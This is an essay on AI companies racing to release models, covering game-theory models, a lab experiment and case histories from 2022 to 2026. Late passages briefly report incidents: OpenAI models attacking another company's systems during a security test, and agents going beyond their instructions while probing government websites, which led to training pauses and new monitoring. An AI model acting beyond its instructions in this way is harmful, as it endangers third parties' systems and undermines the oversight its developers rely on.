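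If this is right, the effect of hype depends heavily on whether it gives more money to existing developers or attracts new ones. Three established companies might spend the money on more safety work, while 20 startups sharing the same amount might spend most of it on speed. However, the models disagree about the effect of adding competitors. In Polborn's earlier model, two is usually the worst number, because with more competitors a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. The later paper, which he also co-wrote, assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

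Limiting access to computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, reports their suggestion that governments could limit the number of developers and then support those that remain. A cautious public AI project could also help. So could a believable promise by one company to go slowly, because its rivals would then have less reason to hurry. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each of them spend more on safety without falling behind.

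Many specialists consider racing one of the most serious risks from AI. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest-rated risk. They also estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics will cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, by late 2030 if current practices continue.

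### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, every round had a 20% chance of being the last.

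The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their play, and it didn't. After seeing that behavior differed from their original model, the researchers added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

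The scoring may explain why raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had so little effect. In a nine-round game against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole prize. Even with the 90% maximum, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback. Because such a small lead won everything, the race models would also predict a lot of risk-taking.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players who had themselves just played Safe, the coefficient in the fullest model was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The coefficient fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the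 apparent copying may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but its evidence that falling behind makes them reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient –0.296, p = 0.048), but this result was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (–0.238, p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

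The experiment also cannot show whether hype speeds up a race, because everyone knew the true prize and could see their opponent's real progress. A direct test would keep the prize at 100 units but tell some players, chosen at random, that it might be worth 300. A second group would know the true prize but be told that their opponent had received the exaggerated figure. If this group also played Unsafe more often, expecting a rival to believe the hype would be enough to start a race, as it is in the invented example. A third group would play for a real prize of 300, to separate the effect of exaggeration from that of a large reward. The researchers could vary reports of the opponent's progress in the same way, and have some people play alone, since every participant in the original experiment had a rival.

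## The record of releases, 2022 to 2026

### ChatGPT and the chatbot Anthropic held back

OpenAI seems to have launched ChatGPT when it did because of a rumor about a rival. In June 2026 Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had considered releasing a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 Sam Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and they had two weeks to do it. According to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product. Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, but he also wanted to see how ordinary people would use the chatbot.

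This deployment was probably premature, since OpenAI might otherwise have waited about four more months. But hype had little to do with it. The boom had not started, and the rumor was true. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022. Altman may not have known that Anthropic was holding Claude back to do safety research. Reuters names no safety test that OpenAI dropped to meet the deadline, though two weeks left little time to look for the chatbot's faults.

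In an October 2023 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discussed Anthropic's decision to delay Claude. The report was about "costly signals", statements or actions that others can believe because backing down would hurt the sender. They thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so this was an unusually public criticism of the company.

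The delay certainly set Anthropic back. By Reuters' account, it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. But holding back can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it, and Anthropic explained its decision later. In a race driven by fear of missing out, a firm waits only if it expects the other to wait, and Altman expected the opposite. It is hard to say whether an announcement in mid-2022 would have helped. Altman might have relaxed because Anthropic was not going to release its chatbot, or hurried because he learned it had one.

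### Bing and Bard

Google was cautious about chatbots before ChatGPT. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. By January 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the attention around ChatGPT was pressuring Google and Meta to move faster, and Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

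Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Google's reviews scored each product's readiness in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance there, told colleagues that a score of 80% or 85% on fairness, meaning the reduction of bias, might be enough for a launch, though some categories, such as child safety, would still need 100%. In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message calling the company's new chatbot, Bard, "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. One tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly cause a crash.

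In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai answered that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. She also told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders made the final decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, with disclaimers and extra guardrails.

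Google's release of Bard is the best-documented case of the argument's last step, from racing to premature deployment. Within months of a rival's success, Google lowered a launch standard and went ahead despite its own reviewers' objections. Some employees, however, thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, which came out in February 2023, fits the argument less well. Ethicists and other employees had raised concerns about the planned chatbot months before ChatGPT existed. Chief executive Satya Nadella had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it. He had seen OpenAI's newest model, so a real advance probably started the push, and ChatGPT's popularity then made it more urgent. In March, Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its main ethics teams, though its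 chief responsible AI officer said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

That month a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that sometimes it is only weeks ahead of the loser. This kind of exaggeration may matter most in a race, because overestimating the first-mover advantage can be enough to make a firm release early. The evidence for that advantage was mixed even then. Google, for example, had entered the search business years after the first search engines.

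Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's Bing event. Later that week Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall to a wrong answer in a promotional video and a disappointing Google event, which fed investors' worries that Alphabet was losing ground to Microsoft. BGR's *Google’s own employees think Bard, its ChatGPT competitor, is being ‘rushed’* (2023) reported complaints from inside the company.

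Investors penalized Google for both a mistake and a delay, and how much each mattered cannot be inferred from one day's trading. Google released Bard six weeks later, but it could have taken the reaction as a reason either to test more carefully or to launch sooner.

### Faster releases in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well and cost little to use. Altman called it impressive and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", as The Hill reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Companies seldom say so openly that a competitor is making them speed up, but in this case OpenAI was responding to accurate news about a good model rather than to hype.

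The episode also runs against the hype argument because OpenAI hurried even though investors had become less excited about American AI companies. Stock markets fell because R1 appeared to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. OpenAI had not badly overestimated its lead, either. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told officials it was four to six months ahead. DeepSeek arrived five months later, and the surprise was that a Chinese company had caught up first.

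In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that GPT-4 had received six months of testing, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Six months may be too long to expect from a company that had begun to release related models every few months, since testers can reuse much of their earlier work.

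Better evidence came from METR, which tests models for OpenAI. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had evaluated the new o3 model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software. METR expected that more effort would bring out higher performance. Testers who miss some of what a model can do may also underestimate how dangerous it is. It is therefore fairly well established that testing was shortened, but less clear why. Neither METR's statement nor the number of days shows whether OpenAI would have allowed more time if it had no rivals.

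Competition can also delay a release, because a company has a reason to keep working on a product that would look second-best. In July 2025 Altman indefinitely postponed an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, and said it needed more safety tests. This was a sensible reason, because a company cannot take such a model back once people have copied it. But the Chinese startup Moonshot had just released a strong open-weight model, and The Washington Times reported that some observers thought this had helped prompt the delay.

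Altman declared a "code red" that December, after Google released Gemini 3. In a memo, he told staff to put off work on advertising and AI agents and to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025) relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in the month. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

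OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped but was not why the model was coming out that week. Fortune (2025) noted that customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo. That is compatible with the report of a changed date, since OpenAI could have had a nearly finished model and released it a week or two early. Simo said the company released models only after following its safety protocols. The employees who wanted more time may have been thinking about quality rather than safety.

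Hype may have contributed indirectly. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* connected Altman's alarm to the $1.4 trillion of deals that OpenAI had to pay for, which it could hardly do if customers left ChatGPT. To the extent that inflated expectations led OpenAI to sign those deals, they made Gemini 3 more alarming. But Gemini 3 was also a better model than OpenAI's. Less than three years after Schillace's email, OpenAI, which had started the chatbot boom, was trying to catch up with Google.

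### Anthropic's policy change and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and it originally committed the company to pausing if those safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened that commitment. According to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, the company argued that pausing while "less careful actors" went ahead could make the world less safe.

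Anthropic's argument is close to the reasoning in Polborn's model, where one developer's extra care doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Companies rarely give their competitors' behavior as a reason for relaxing a safety rule, as Anthropic did here. But its argument doesn't depend on any exaggeration about AI, and the change followed negotiations with the Pentagon, so government pressure may have played a part. The argument also assumes that nobody would follow Anthropic's example, whereas Imbrie, Daniels and Toner had hoped that costly restraint might influence others.

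Two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic nonetheless said it would not broadly release Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It published a 244-page account of the model the same day. *The Deferral Trap*, published by the University of Maryland, describes the alternative, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their own systems before other developers had similar models.

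In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this a marketing routine of "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. He saw a precedent in 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic.

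An unnamed Project Glasswing participant cited in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) also thought some of the public statements were exaggerated. He saw Mythos as just a better coding model and said it was wrong to suggest that someone could send it off to hack critical systems with a single command. Anthropic replied that the delay gave defenders time to make repairs. With about 50 partners, it had found more than 10,000 flaws of the most serious kinds in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 problems in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Anthropic's previous model.

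The participant and Anthropic may both be right, because finding security flaws is largely a coding task. Hundreds of repairs to a widely used browser are good evidence that Mythos was a real advance, but not that every claim about it was accurate. The participant's complaint was about what Mythos could do on its own.

The sequence Marcus describes also fits sincere caution. A company worried about a model would hold it back, warn people, let them fix their software, add safeguards and then release it. The rise in Anthropic's valuation shows that investors welcomed the news, but not that Anthropic announced it for their benefit. If the warning was marketing, it risked prompting government restrictions. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, and kept the ban for more than two weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s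 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the government's changes of mind partly to uncertainty about what the technology could do.

In remarks published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call warnings of human extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He accepted that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he thought they were mostly frightened of what they were building and wanted someone to stop the race, though they wrongly believed this was impossible. He also said that some of them wanted to make a lot of money.

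Krueger's history shows that the companies did not invent the danger to sell AI, but they may still use it for that purpose, since a company can promote itself with a warning it believes. For the hype argument, the evidence behind a warning matters more than its sincerity. By that standard, Anthropic's claims about software flaws hold up fairly well, but its claims about what Mythos could do unaided are harder to judge.

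### OpenAI's training pauses

By the summer of 2026, developers had actual incidents to worry about as well as forecasts. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks because the model failed in ways that the usual pre-release tests had not caught. The same month, OpenAI models attacked another company's systems during an internal security test.

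On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two reasons: the July attack, and tests suggesting that a coming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI was therefore applying a rule it had written more than a year earlier, so it is less likely to have invented the pause for publicity.

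OpenAI also accepted lasting burdens, though a company that only wanted favorable headlines could have chosen something less demanding. Fortune (2026) reported that a new monitoring system was designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. Staff had to stop the training run or test if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The Chinese business news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

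Liu quotes skeptics online who called the pause fashionable marketing, or wondered whether AI companies would start to blame safety for training runs that were going badly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether these suspicions were right. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. By early September Nvidia's chief executive was writing that GPT-6 Astra meant "AGI has arrived". The pause may have made training safer, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had become more patient about releases.

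A second pause came in late September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had halted training after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while collecting information from government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. By then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

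Both companies were also racing to go public at the time. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. According to Reuters, Altman clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready so quickly, though he said publicly that he did not want to rush.

The share sales are a reason to suspect that the pauses were marketing, but also a reason to take them seriously. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed. Liu reports that the company's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion in second-quarter revenue, though the two companies count revenue differently. Delaying its largest training run could have put OpenAI further behind. But if the run was going badly, the pause set it back much less,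 so the training records would be useful evidence.

The calls to slow down are easier to doubt, because a company can ask for a general slowdown and keep working at full speed until everyone agrees. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company may lose by stopping alone. But readers can't tell from the public statement alone whether the company means it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September and accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) distrusts Anthropic but wants harder evidence from Coxon, who seems to have worked there for only a few months. Another Anthropic researcher agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He thought that the company was trying its best but that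 it did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

### What the cases leave out

These cases are not a fair sample of releases. Journalists write about launches that went badly or that employees tried to stop, and hardly anyone reports that a company kept to its testing schedule when a rival launched. The record probably makes shortened testing look more common than it is, although companies may also have cut tests without reporters finding out.

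Most of the evidence about motives is also secondhand. The account of ChatGPT's two-week deadline comes from unnamed people recalling events more than three years earlier. Gennai and her critics give different reasons for her edits to the same document. Even a direct statement, such as Altman's promise to bring releases forward, may be partly meant to reassure customers and investors.

Hype and real progress also rose together. GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of the professional tasks in OpenAI's own test, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. Rivals who hurried in response may have believed exaggerated claims about the improvement, but its actual size would have given them good reason to hurry anyway.
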